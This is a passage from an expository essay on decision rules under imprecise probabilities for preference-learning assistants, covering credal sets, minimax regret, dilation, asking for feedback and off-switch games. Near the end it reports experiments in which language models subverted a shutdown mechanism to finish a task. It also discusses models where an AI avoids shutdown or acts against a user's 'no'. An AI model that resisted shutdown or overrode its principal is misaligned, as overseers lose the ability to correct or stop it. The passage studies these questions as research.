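| 0.1 to 1 | Move | Move | Move | Move |

A learner that stalls never leaves the first row, so a maximin assistant would keep the meeting where it is no matter how often the principal asked to move it. Under the three permissive rules, the assistant could still either move the meeting or leave it in place.

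### Adding a third option

The three permissive rules always give the same result when there are two options and one has a known value, but they can differ when there are more options. Suppose the assistant could also move the meeting to the afternoon, which is exactly as good for the principal as the morning is bad. Suppose also that the lunchtime slot now causes a small clash, so leaving the meeting there is worth −0.1.

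Under every member, either the morning or the afternoon has an expected value of at least 0, so leaving the meeting at lunchtime is never the best option and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it, because neither the morning nor the afternoon beats it under every member. Maximin chooses it, because its value of −0.1 is better than the worst case of −1 for the morning or the afternoon. But if the assistant can toss a fair coin between morning and afternoon, the toss has an expected value of 0 under every member. Maximality then rules out lunchtime too, and maximin chooses the toss.

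Troffaes gives a similar example with bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. E-admissibility permits three bets: one that pays 4 on heads, one that pays 4 on tails, and one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Maximality also permits a sure payment of 2.35, which is never the best choice but which no single bet always beats. Interval dominance permits these four and a bet that pays 4.10 on heads and loses 0.30 on tails, even though the bet that pays 4 on heads has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. It permits the extra bet because it compares only each bet's lowest and highest expected values. Maximin permits only the sure 2.35.

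Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option can change the learner's choice even if the learner doesn't choose the new option. Suppose the morning is worth between −0.8 and 1. With only two options, the largest possible regret is 0.8 for moving the meeting and 1 for doing nothing, so the assistant moves the meeting. Suppose the assistant can also cancel the meeting, which is worth −3 times whatever the morning is worth. The largest possible regret is then 3.2 for moving, 2.4 for doing nothing and 4 for cancelling. The assistant now does nothing, although its information about the morning hasn't changed.

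### Where the worst case comes from

The limits of −1 and 1 came from the builder, not from the principal's feedback, and the minimax regret choice depends on them. If the lower limit were −3 instead, the assistant should make the move with probability 0.25. If the upper limit were 3 instead, that probability would be 0.75. If the assistant can't randomize, raising the upper limit from 1 to 1.01 makes moving the only choice that minimizes maximum regret.

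Maximin leads to the same decision for any lower limit below 0, which makes it look safer, but that decision depends on which option the builder gave a fixed value. The builder could instead set the value of moving at 0 and let the value of doing nothing range from −1 to 1. The gap between the options would stay the same under every reward function, but maximin would now favor moving the meeting. Feedback can't show which version is right, because choices reveal only differences in reward. Minimax regret, maximality and E-admissibility use only differences between options, so this change doesn't affect them.

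Removing the limits altogether doesn't help. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a person always takes the first of three available actions, and the learner must then act in a new environment where that action leaves the learner where it started. This is like a station with three train lines where the person always took line 1. Under the new timetable, line 1 no longer runs, so choosing it means staying at the station.

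One reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives k for every day spent away from the station and 0 for a day at the station. Under it, all three lines were equally good before, but choosing line 1 now loses k on every day after the first. Another gives k each time the person chooses line 1, k for every day at line 1's old destination, and 0 otherwise. Under this one, choosing line 2 or line 3 now loses k every day. Since k can be as large as we like, every choice has an infinite worst-case loss. So does every random mixture, because it gives lines 2 and 3 some probability. All policies are therefore equal under the worst-case rule, and any of them is allowed.

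The meeting has the same problem if nothing limits the value of the move, since regret then has no maximum for either option or for the coin toss. The worst-case method that Lazzati and Metelli review limits every reward to between −1 and 1. They point out that it isn't clear what bias this limit introduces compared with another. A builder who uses minimax regret should at least be able to explain why the harm from the move can't exceed the limit.

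### Best case, worst case and average case

The best-case, worst-case and average-case methods that Lazzati and Metelli distinguish all start from the feasible reward set.

*Best-case* methods pick any reward function in the set and plan as if it were the true one. For the meeting, that could mean assuming the move is worth either 1 or −1. The result is good if the guess is right, but Lazzati and Metelli cite several experiments in which such policies failed to carry over to new environments. *Worst-case* methods apply minimax regret to the reward functions within chosen limits. Lazzati and Metelli think these methods may be too cautious, and the calculation is generally hard because it requires maximising a convex function.

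*Average-case* methods give each feasible reward function a weight and minimise the average shortfall, which is the best achievable reward minus the reward the learner's policy earns. The learner can change only the reward its policy earns. Because a policy's total reward is a sum, its weighted average across the reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. The learner can therefore minimise the average shortfall by calculating this average function, called the *reward centroid*, and planning for it.

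Lazzati and Metelli use their environment-specific prior for the weights, which gives the centroid a simple form. If the expert acts optimally and always takes the same action in a given situation, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to the others in each situation the expert reached. In situations the expert never reached, each of n actions gets 1/n. If the expert's choices are Boltzmann-rational, an action's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency to that of the most common action.

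In one illustration of the method, the learner is on a 10-by-10 grid and can move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment, each directional action moves the learner the opposite way. In one simulation, the expert had pressed "right" for a few steps and then stayed put. A learner following the centroid policy mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert had taken them. The policy behaved much like one built to match how often the expert took each action in each cell, except that it treated all visited cells as equally important.

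The learner's choice can depend on how much it discounts future rewards. Suppose the expert pressed "right" three times and then stayed, and the learner starts in the same cell. The learner could press "left" three times to reach the expert's final cell, with no reward for those steps, and then stay there for a reward of 1 per step. Or it could press "right" for a reward of 1, which moves it to an unvisited cell on the other side, return for a reward of 0.2, and repeat. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first plan is worth 17.1 and the second 12.2, so the learner goes to the final cell. With a discount factor of 0.7, the values are 1.1 and 2.2, so it goes back and forth near the start. If the principal cared about reaching the final cell, the learner with the lower discount factor would not help them.

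The simulations use small grids and assume complete knowledge of how the expert acts in every cell the expert reached. They show what the policies do, but not whether a principal would like the result. Averaging with even weights also leaves the assistant indifferent about the meeting, like the A/B learner with a flat prior.

### Breaking ties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Williamson's objection that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis because they leave so many options incomparable. It replies that one of the reasons for using sets is that they can represent incomparable options. This is a good defence of representing beliefs as sets, but the assistant still has to do something about the meeting.

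The assistant could keep the status quo. This is predictable and suits a principal who dislikes surprises, but the builder has to define the status quo, which isn't always easy. If the calendar software will move a meeting at noon unless someone stops it, the assistant moves the meeting by doing nothing. The rule also doesn't help when the assistant must choose between two changes, and an assistant that follows it whenever many possible values fit the evidence may rarely be useful.

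Tossing a coin halves the largest expected regret, but only before the coin lands. Afterwards, the assistant either moves the meeting or doesn't, and its regret could still be 1. Tossing a coin for each principal does spread the risk across them. If a million people use the assistant and all of them would hate the move, about half will avoid it. People may still object if they find out that a coin decided when they meet their manager.

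A second criterion can choose among the options that the first one permits, and the order in which they are applied can change the choice. In Troffaes's example, maximin alone takes the sure payment of 2.35. If the learner applies E-admissibility first and maximin second, it rejects the sure payment and takes the mixed bet, whose worst expected value is 2.28. A builder who thinks the learner should only take options that are best under at least one member of the credal set would accept this slightly lower worst case. The second criterion usually brings back an assumption that the wide prior was supposed to avoid, such as the reward limits in minimax regret or the weights in the centroid. But it does so only for choices that the credal set leaves open, which seems better than making that assumption everywhere.

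The assistant could also ask the principal to choose. For the meeting, this is obviously the right option if the principal is available and a question would bother them less than a wrong guess.

### Permitted choices that add up to a loss

Breaking ties one at a time creates another problem. Suppose each change to the meeting time inconveniences the attendees, which reduces the value of the change by 0.2. Moving the meeting from lunchtime to the morning is now worth between −1.2 and 0.8, so the three permissive rules allow it. Moving it back is also worth between −1.2 and 0.8, so they allow that too. After both moves, the meeting is at lunchtime again and the principal has lost 0.4 for certain.

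With these values, an assistant that randomised by minimax regret would move the meeting with probability 0.4 at each opportunity. Over a hundred opportunities it would make about forty changes, for a total loss of 8, although the time of the meeting makes a difference of at most 1. Randomising once and keeping the result would avoid most of this loss.

A learner can also miss a guaranteed gain by refusing bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with two bets, offered one after the other on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet's expected value could be anywhere from −10 to 15, depending on the bias, so the permissive rules allow the learner to refuse either one. But refusing both gives 0, while accepting both guarantees 5. Maximin is worse here, because a learner that applies it to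 each bet separately must refuse both.

A learner with a single prior never makes this mistake. The first bet has a positive expected value if the probability of heads is below 0.6, and the second does if that probability is above 0.4, so any single prior favours at least one of them. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses an argument of this kind to conclude that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities.

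Elga originally claimed that no acceptable rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, two replies found a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. An agent who uses minimax regret without a coin also accepts each bet, since accepting can fall short by at most 10 and refusing by as much as 15. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. They also defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets.

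A natural fix is to choose a whole plan at the start. There are four plans for the two bets, and accepting both beats refusing both under every member of the set, so maximality rules out refusing both. It also rules out moving the meeting and then moving it back, because leaving the meeting alone is better by 0.4 under every member. Maximin also does better when applied to plans, because it then selects the plan of accepting both bets, which guarantees 5.

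Accepting only the second bet is a permitted plan, but a learner that has refused the first bet must then accept the second, even though it could have refused the same bet if nobody had offered the first. The coin and the payments on the second bet are the same in both cases. For a person, having refused an earlier bet looks like an odd reason to accept this one. The objection seems less serious for machines, because a builder can program an assistant to remember and follow its plan, but the assistant still has to know which choices are coming. If the second bet is a surprise, the learner can avoid refusing both only by treating its earlier refusal as a reason to accept.

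*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) defends a rule that looks ahead and gives the right answer in Elga's case, then constructs a more elaborate sequence of choices that is harder for agents with imprecise credences to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even if every rule failed, this would not show that sets of probabilities are a bad model of belief, since people who face incommensurable goods have similar trouble with sequences of choices. That may be a sound defence of the model, but a builder still needs a rule that doesn't waste the principal's time or money.

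### Language models that answer only when the set allows it

Interval dominance needs only the lower and upper probability of each option, which makes it practical for large systems. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) uses it to decide when a language model should answer a question. The method adds five small trained modules, called adapters, to one frozen model. The adapters differ in size, in which parts of the model they adjust, and in which random sample of the training data they learn from. Each adapter gives every possible answer a probability, and the smallest and largest of the five become the answer's lower and upper probability.

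The model commits to an answer only if its lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that no other answer dominates. For open-ended questions, the method groups differently worded answers by meaning. It also raises each meaning's upper probability by the probability of any answers the model didn't generate, which makes the model more cautious.

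On two multiple-choice tests, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions, and 90% to 98% of those answers were right. The sets contained 1.1 to 1.5 options on average and included the right one 89% to 98% of the time. Averaging the same five adapters and answering the same number of questions, most confident first, gave accuracy within two percentage points of the rule's. The rule's main benefit is therefore that nobody has to choose a confidence threshold.

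The models also committed to an answer less often when the evidence was bad. On open-ended questions about short passages, they committed on 31% to 48% of questions, and 91% to 96% of those answers were right. When the passage was replaced or altered, they committed on only 4% to 8%, and no more than a third of those answers were right. Agreement between the adapters was therefore a poor sign of accuracy for the answers they still gave after the passage was changed.

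Adapters can also disagree for trivial reasons. On another test with passages, the models committed on at most 6% of questions, partly because one adapter wrote its answers in lower case while the others used capitals. By contrast, one model committed on 97% of harmful requests, compared with 38% of harmless ones, because all its adapters refused the harmful ones. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that commitment measures the model's agreement with itself.

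The credal set in these models is far from vacuous, since a model with a vacuous set would never commit to an answer. Adding adapters can only widen the probability ranges. In one test, a single first word dominated all others on 39% of questions with two adapters, but on only 27% with five. All five adapters share the same underlying model, so they can all repeat its mistakes.

Manchingal and colleagues also offer maximin as a second criterion, for developers who know how costly a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and silence 0, maximin answers when the lower probability is at least

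$$\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

When κ is 1, acting is worth between −1 and 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, as in the meeting case. The model then answers only if an answer's lower probability is at least 0.5. The two rules agreed on at least 98.4% of prompts in every test at this setting, which makes sense because an answer with a lower probability above 0.5 always dominates the other answers. One model answered 54% of the questions about passages with 93% accuracy when κ was 0.5, and 16% with 100% accuracy when κ was 4.

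### Separating risk from ignorance

Maximin over a credal set guards against ignorance of the probabilities, but it still averages over outcomes under each distribution in the set. Suppose the assistant knows that moving the meeting is equally likely to be worth −1 or 1. The set then contains only one distribution, and moving has an expected value of 0, the same as doing nothing, so maximin ranks the two equally. A principal who can't tolerate the bad outcome would want the assistant to leave the meeting alone.

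*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) handles risk and ignorance with separate settings. For risk, it uses *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If that share is 100%, the measure is the average loss over all outcomes. For ignorance, it builds a credal set from the relevant data with a version of the threshold rule for dropping failed priors, using α as the threshold. The learner then applies maximin to the risk-averse objective over that set.

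In their driving task, a car can take a short route through three hazardous cells or a longer, safe detour. The short route is better on average but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. The agents learn from a fixed record that contains k observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximised its estimated average reward always took the short route. A risk-averse agent that used the same estimates avoided the short route when the record contained crashes, but took it when the record contained none, because it then estimated the risk at zero. The agent with the credal set did not crash at any value of k.

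The second agent is dangerous because a small sample can easily contain no crashes even when the cells are hazardous. If the three cells are equally hazardous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time. With five observations of each, the chance of seeing no crash is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. With α set at 0.15, the upper bound on a cell's crash probability is still 0.32 after five safe observations, and it takes about fifty to bring it down to 0.04. The cautious agent therefore takes longer drives, which bring no benefit if the cells turn out to be harmless.

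Löhr and colleagues also tested the method on medical images that they corrupted to different degrees. It matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on the worst outcomes. Its average was slightly worse on the cleanest images and better on the most corrupted ones.

The driving agent knows exactly how bad a crash is compared with a delay, and lacks only the probability of a crash. An assistant with a vacuous prior over the principal's values would have to set α and the worst share without knowing which outcomes are bad. If it doesn't know whether the principal would rather arrive late or risk a crash, it can't try to avoid the worst outcomes without assuming what they are.

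## Asking for feedback and deferring to the principal

When the principal is available, the assistant has a third option, which is to ask whether to move the lunchtime meeting. Suppose the answer is always correct and the assistant acts on it, but the interruption does the principal harm c, measured on the same scale as the value of the move. Asking is then worth the value of the move minus c if the move is good, and −c if it is bad. The thresholds that follow come from a worked example, not from published results.

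A maximin assistant never asks the principal whether to move the meeting. In the worst case, the move is worth −1, so the principal says to leave the meeting alone and the assistant has lost c by asking. Doing nothing without asking guarantees 0, which is better than −c however small c is.

Under minimax regret, the assistant asks whenever c is below 0.5, because asking always falls short of the best option by exactly c, while tossing a fair coin can fall short by up to 0.5. If the move is worth between −L and U, the assistant asks whenever c is below LU/(L + U), the maximum regret of the best weighted coin. This threshold is about 0.17 for a range of −0.2 to 1. Once the whole range is above 0, the assistant stops asking.

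| Decision rule | Costs at which the assistant asks |
|---|---|
| Expected value, flat prior from −1 to 1 | Below 0.25 |
| Maximin | None |
| Minimax regret with a coin | Below 0.5 |
| Minimax regret without a coin | Below 1 |
| E-admissibility | May ask at up to 0.5 |
| Maximality | May ask at up to 0.5 with a coin, or 1 without |

An answer is worth at most 0.5 under any member of the vacuous prior. It is worth exactly 0.5 only under the member that gives equal probability to −1 and 1.

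*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information separately for each decision rule. For maximin, it is the best guaranteed value with the information minus the best guaranteed value without it, which is 0 for the meeting. This result depends on lunchtime being available as a safe option. In Iskandar's counter-example, there are only two options, one worth 1 and the other −1. If the assistant had to choose between morning and afternoon with these values, it could guarantee −1 without an answer and 1 with one. Under maximin it would then give up as much as 2 to ask, although the answer is worth at most 1 under any single prior. If it could choose by tossing a coin, it could guarantee an expected value of 0 without asking, and it would give up at most 1 to ask.

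Maximin's choice again depends on which option the builder gave a fixed value. If the builder had given the fixed value to moving the meeting, the assistant would move it without asking.

Real answers contain mistakes. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.9 and the assistant commits in advance to doing what the principal says. Its largest expected shortfall is then 0.1 + c, so under minimax regret it asks whenever c is below 0.4. If c is below 0.036, asking three times and following the majority is better than asking once. Asking helps even with a vacuous prior, as long as the assistant keeps its commitment. If it instead updates every prior in its set and chooses afresh, it stalls because the answer doesn't help it choose.

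### Choosing which question to ask

An assistant with many decisions ahead can't ask about all of them. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret to choose both questions and actions. Their learner starts with lower and upper bounds on the reward for each action in each situation, then repeats four steps.

1. Find the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.
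2. Find the *witness*, the reward function within the bounds that makes this policy look worst compared with the best policy.
3. Give each situation-action pair a score, which is the distance between its bounds multiplied by how often the learner's policy, or the best policy under the witness, uses that pair. Pick the pair with the highest score.
4. Ask whether the reward for that pair is at least the midpoint of its bounds. Either answer halves the range.

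The learner stops when the largest possible regret is small enough.

Suppose the meeting could be in the morning, worth 4 to 8, the afternoon, worth 2 to 9, or the evening, worth −10 to 3. If the assistant can't randomise, it picks the morning, whose largest regret is 5. In the witness, the morning is worth 4 and the afternoon 9. The evening has the widest range, but neither policy uses it, so the assistant asks whether the afternoon is worth at least 5.5. If the answer is no, the morning's largest regret falls to 1.5. If the answer is yes, the assistant switches to the afternoon, whose largest regret is 2.5.

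Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the learner needed fewer than 100 questions to find a policy whose maximum regret was zero. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50, but the learner needed the remaining questions to prove it. By the end, the total width of the bounds on the rewards was still 68% of its original value. A learner that always asked about the widest range cut the total width to 16%, but its regret fell more slowly. In a simulated task of sharing resources between two computer servers, with 900 situation-action pairs, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the learner had asked about only 12% of the pairs. When the learner used maximin policies instead of minimax regret, the same scoring rule led it to ask about 68% of the pairs.

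The simulated users never made a mistake, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. Like other learners that rule out reward functions, theirs can't recover if a wrong answer excludes the true reward function.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) identifies two further limits of this approach. The approach bounds the regret after the last question, but sets no limit in advance on the number of questions. The bound also generally doesn't hold when the available policies change, as expected from a learner that stops with 68% of its uncertainty remaining. The transplant study therefore tries to recover each stakeholder's weights on the different criteria, so that others can combine and reuse them. Minimax regret can also recover the weights if the learner applies it to every possible set of weights. If the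 weights are scaled to a vector of length 1, a regret of at most ε²/2 puts the estimate within ε of the true weights, so an accuracy of 0.1 requires a regret of at most 0.005.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), another successor, keeps the worst-case reasoning but applies it to how much the learner will find out. It recommends the feedback that would be most informative if each option turned out to contain its least informative data. The options can be different kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations from an optimal expert in one environment or from a noisier expert in another.

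Several other recent methods use a single prior. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot asks a person which of two possible movements they prefer, choosing the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the reward weights. Its prior is flat on the features that earlier evidence left open and narrow on the rest, so it asks mostly about the open ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a bell-curve belief over a compressed set of model parameters, and a fixed budget of questions. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) does judge its results by regret, but it uses the average shortfall under the true preferences, not the worst case over the reward functions that remain possible.

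The format of a question also matters. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) built a robot that chooses between formats such as approvals, corrections and demonstrations. It considers how informative each format has been, how much effort it takes the person, and how likely they are to respond. They too assume that any feedback is accurate.

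A learner with a vacuous prior can't rank noisy questions by expected information. In the A/B case with 90% accuracy, the expected information from an answer is 0.53 bits under the 50/50 prior in the learner's set and zero under the priors that are already certain. Every other question of this kind has the same range.

### Answers that widen the range

Some decision rules lead an assistant to refuse even free information. The cause is dilation, in which an answer widens the assistant's range of probabilities, sometimes no matter what the answer is.

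Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain this with two urns, but the example works just as well with two flatmates, Sam and Kim. Exactly one of them likes chilli, and the assistant has no idea which. One of them has ordered dinner, and each is equally likely to have done so. Adding chilli is worth 3 to the person who likes it and −1 to the other. Every member of the credal set gives a probability of exactly 0.5 that the person who ordered likes chilli, whatever probability it gives that Sam does, so adding chilli has an expected value of 1 under every member.

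Now suppose the assistant can find out who ordered. If it was Sam, the probability that chilli is welcome ranges from 0 to 1, and the expected value of adding it ranges from −1 to 3. Both ranges are the same if it was Kim. A maximin assistant leaves the chilli out in both cases, which is worth 0. If it can foresee this, it will give up any value up to 1 to avoid finding out who ordered.

An agent that used any single member of the credal set as its prior would not pay for this. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single prior who maximises expected value never expects to lose by getting free information before a choice. If the agent's prior gives Sam a probability of 0.9, its expected value is 1 without the information and 1.3 with it, because it would add chilli for Sam but not for Kim. If the prior gives Sam 0.5, the expected value is 1 either way.

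A learner that uses an observation can do much worse than one that ignores it. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) considers a learner that has to guess whether a claim is true. The learner knows the claim's probability, then makes an observation that dilates that probability to the whole range from 0 to 1. If the probability was 0.99, a learner that ignored the observation would be wrong 1% of the time. A learner that used it and minimised its worst expected loss would guess by tossing a coin and be wrong half the time.

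The philosopher Roger White argues that dilation shows a defect in the theory. He would say that if the assistant knows its range will be 0 to 1 whoever ordered, the range should already be 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two later sets of distributions differ even though their ranges match, because the distribution that makes it certain Sam likes chilli moves to 1 if Sam ordered and to 0 if Kim did. The original 0.5 also came from the symmetry of the set-up, not from a large body of evidence about anyone's tastes. This defends the assistant's beliefs, but it doesn't justify giving something up to avoid learning who ordered.

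Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they blame the decision rule for this and don't want to give up imprecise probabilities. They prefer a permissive rule, and prove that it never requires such a payment, although it sometimes allows one. A builder could use a rule of this kind and add an instruction to accept free information whenever the rule permits.

Another reply is that the learner should choose its whole plan in advance. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes two games against a bookie who picks the least favourable distribution. If the bookie picks before the information arrives, the agent's best plan may be to ignore it, but if the bookie picks afterwards, the agent should update on it. The first game fits the flatmates better, because nobody changes their tastes after seeing who ordered. Under maximin,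 the best plan is to add chilli whoever ordered, which guarantees an expected value of 1. Iskandar's definition also compares whole plans, so it never gives perfect information a negative value for a maximin assistant.

Minimax regret without coin flips also avoids the problem here. Once the assistant knows who ordered, adding chilli can fall short by up to 1, and leaving it out by up to 3, so it adds chilli, as it would have before.

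### Waiting for approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is the standard model of an assistant that can ask for permission. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If the delay does no harm and the human approves exactly the actions that are good for them, waiting is at least as good in expectation as acting or switching off, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

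Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions how generally this result holds. In one example, an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always correct, waiting for it is worth 40.5, because she approves with probability 0.9 and the booking is then worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the value of waiting falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking when ε is above about 1.2%.

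Good's theorem still holds for Rob, because Rob can listen to Alice without deferring to her. With an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel even if she said no. Neth points out that this undermines a main attraction of the model, which is that uncertainty about preferences was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function. When answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to get right.

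A wider set of priors would make Rob more willing to defer under some rules. Suppose Rob knows only that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and uses minimax regret without randomizing. Booking at once can fall short of the best choice by up to 10, while deferring can fall short by up to 90ε, where ε is the error rate. Rob therefore defers if the error rate is below about 11%. A maximin Rob never defers, because doing nothing guarantees 0. Neth also warns that agents with imprecise probabilities may refuse to learn, so a wide set of priors doesn't guarantee deference either.

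Benavoli and colleagues give more general conditions. In their version of the game, the human first sends the robot a list of preferences, which it uses to estimate how much the human values each option. The robot then compares a new option with the status quo and decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The human's final choice may contain random errors.

| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
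|---|---|---|
| **Human makes no errors** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Human makes errors** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least as high as the alternatives' |

A robot that is sure of the human's values expects to gain nothing from the human's choice, and it loses whenever the human errs. Benavoli and colleagues note that this holds even if the robot is wrong about them. They reach similar conclusions for a human who can answer "cannot tell" when two options are too close.

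Their formula shows how uncertain the robot must be before it defers. Suppose the robot expects the new option to be better by 1, so acting is worth 1, and the human's judgement of each option has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot's uncertainty about the gap has a standard deviation of 1, deferring is worth 0.91, so the robot acts. If that standard deviation is 2, deferring is worth 1.26, so the robot defers.

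A penalty for communicating makes deference less likely. In the second case, the robot would act without asking if the penalty for a question were more than 0.26. With any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who makes no errors. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervising role shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages. This protects supervision, but interruptions burden people, and a robot that ignores that burden may ask far too often.

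They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a new random utility function and 30 noisy preferences. They compared a learner that kept only its best estimate of the function, much as a standard neural network does, with three that kept an approximate probability distribution. The point-estimate learner never deferred, while the other three did and differed little from one another. This suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

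All four learners began with a single prior, a *Gaussian process*, which is a bell-curve distribution over whole functions. The simulated utility functions came from the same kind of distribution. An earlier version of the work, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), likewise assumes that both players know the prior. The results therefore support keeping track of uncertainty, but not any particular way of representing it. If the builder instead used a set of priors that allowed any variance above zero, the robot would be almost certain from the start under some of them, which would favour acting, while others would favour deferring. The robot would need a decision rule to choose between acting and deferring.

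Deference can also fail because the human knows too little. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI system see different things. As a result, even a system that assists a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected shared payoff, but limited communication can make the system defer less often.

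### A learner that never stops asking

A stalled learner is never too confident to defer, but what it does depends on its decision rule. When a safe option is available, maximin still rules out asking, and the permissive rules still don't require it. Under minimax regret, the learner asks if the penalty for asking is small enough, and it asks every time because its range never narrows.

Suppose the same question about the meeting comes up on a hundred days, and moving the meeting is either worth 1 every day or worth −1 every day. Each question loses 0.05, and each answer is right with probability 0.9. A stalled assistant that asks every day and obeys the answer loses 5 from asking and about 10 from acting on about ten wrong answers, which lose 1 each, for a total loss of about 15.

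An assistant whose priors all give each possibility a probability of at least 0.01 could use minimax regret without randomizing and judge each day separately. It would stop asking once one possibility led by three answers, which would take about four questions on average. By then every prior, once updated, would give the principal's preference a probability of at least 0.88, and acting would have a higher expected value than asking again. The assistant's average loss over the hundred days would be less than 1.

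The stalled assistant's approach may still be acceptable when mistakes would be very harmful and the principal has time to check everything. But its safety depends on the principal's answers, and someone who approves a hundred proposals a day may stop reading them. When a decision is urgent, waiting for a reply can also do harm.

A builder can make a learner obey shutdown instructions without relying on the learner's beliefs. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Benavoli and colleagues cite these experiments and propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobeying it. A stalled learner could follow this rule as well as any other learner could. But the rule applies only once the principal has given an instruction,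 and it doesn't help the learner decide when to ask or what to suggest.

A stalled learner is least useful when choosing what to suggest. Benavoli and colleagues describe several ways for a robot to pick its proposals. It can choose the one with the largest expected improvement, with or without allowing for the human's errors, or the one the human is most likely to accept. They call the last strategy "corporate", because it can lead to many small improvements and many messages, which suits a company that charges by use. Each strategy relies on an estimate of what the human wants. A stalled learner's estimate is a range that is the same for every proposal, so the learner might as well pick at random. If only one of a thousand possible arrangements were right, it would need about 500 proposals on average to find that one, even if the principal never made a mistake.

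## Learning to serve someone without holding beliefs about their values

An assistant that can't learn what the principal wants could still rank its proposals by their results. Suppose it has ten rules for arranging the principal's day, such as "no meetings before ten" and "keep Fridays free". Each day it follows one rule, and in the evening the principal gives each rule's plan for that day a penalty from 0 (perfect) to 1 (useless). The assistant can then favour the rules with low penalties without estimating what the principal wants.

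### Multiplicative weights

The standard method is called *multiplicative weights* or *Hedge*. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, presents it for K candidates and T rounds. Every candidate starts with the same weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by e^{−η × penalty}, where η is a learning rate. It chooses the next candidate at random, in proportion to the weights:

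$$P(\text{next choice is } i) = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_K}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\eta \,\times\, \text{total penalty of } i \text{ so far}}$$

When η is 0.136, a rule 10 points behind the best one has about a quarter of its weight, and a rule 50 points behind has about a thousandth.

The measure of success is *regret*, the learner's total penalty minus that of the single best candidate over the whole period. The proof that regret stays small follows the sum of all the weights. This sum can never fall below the weight of the best candidate. But every penalty that the learner expects to suffer shrinks the sum, so a learner that did much worse than the best candidate would have pushed the sum below that limit. This gives

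$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}, \qquad \text{which is } \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T \ln K} \text{ for the best } \eta$$

For ten rules and 1,000 days, the bound is about 34, or 0.034 a day. It holds for any sequence of penalties fixed in advance, even if the principal's tastes change daily. No method can do much better in general. If every penalty is a coin flip, every learner's total penalty over 1,000 days averages 500, while the rule that happens to do best has a lower total, by an amount that approaches the bound as K and T grow.

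The principal is unlikely to judge ten plans every evening. If they judge only the plan that the assistant used, the assistant can divide that plan's penalty by the probability of choosing the rule it followed, and count zero for the other rules. These estimates are right on average but vary a lot. Seldin gives a bound of √(2KT ln K), or about 215 over 1,000 days. The assistant would need 40,000 days instead of 1,000 to bring the bound back to 0.034 a day.

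### What takes the place of the prior

The builder still has to supply a list of candidates, their starting weights and a score that the learner can observe.

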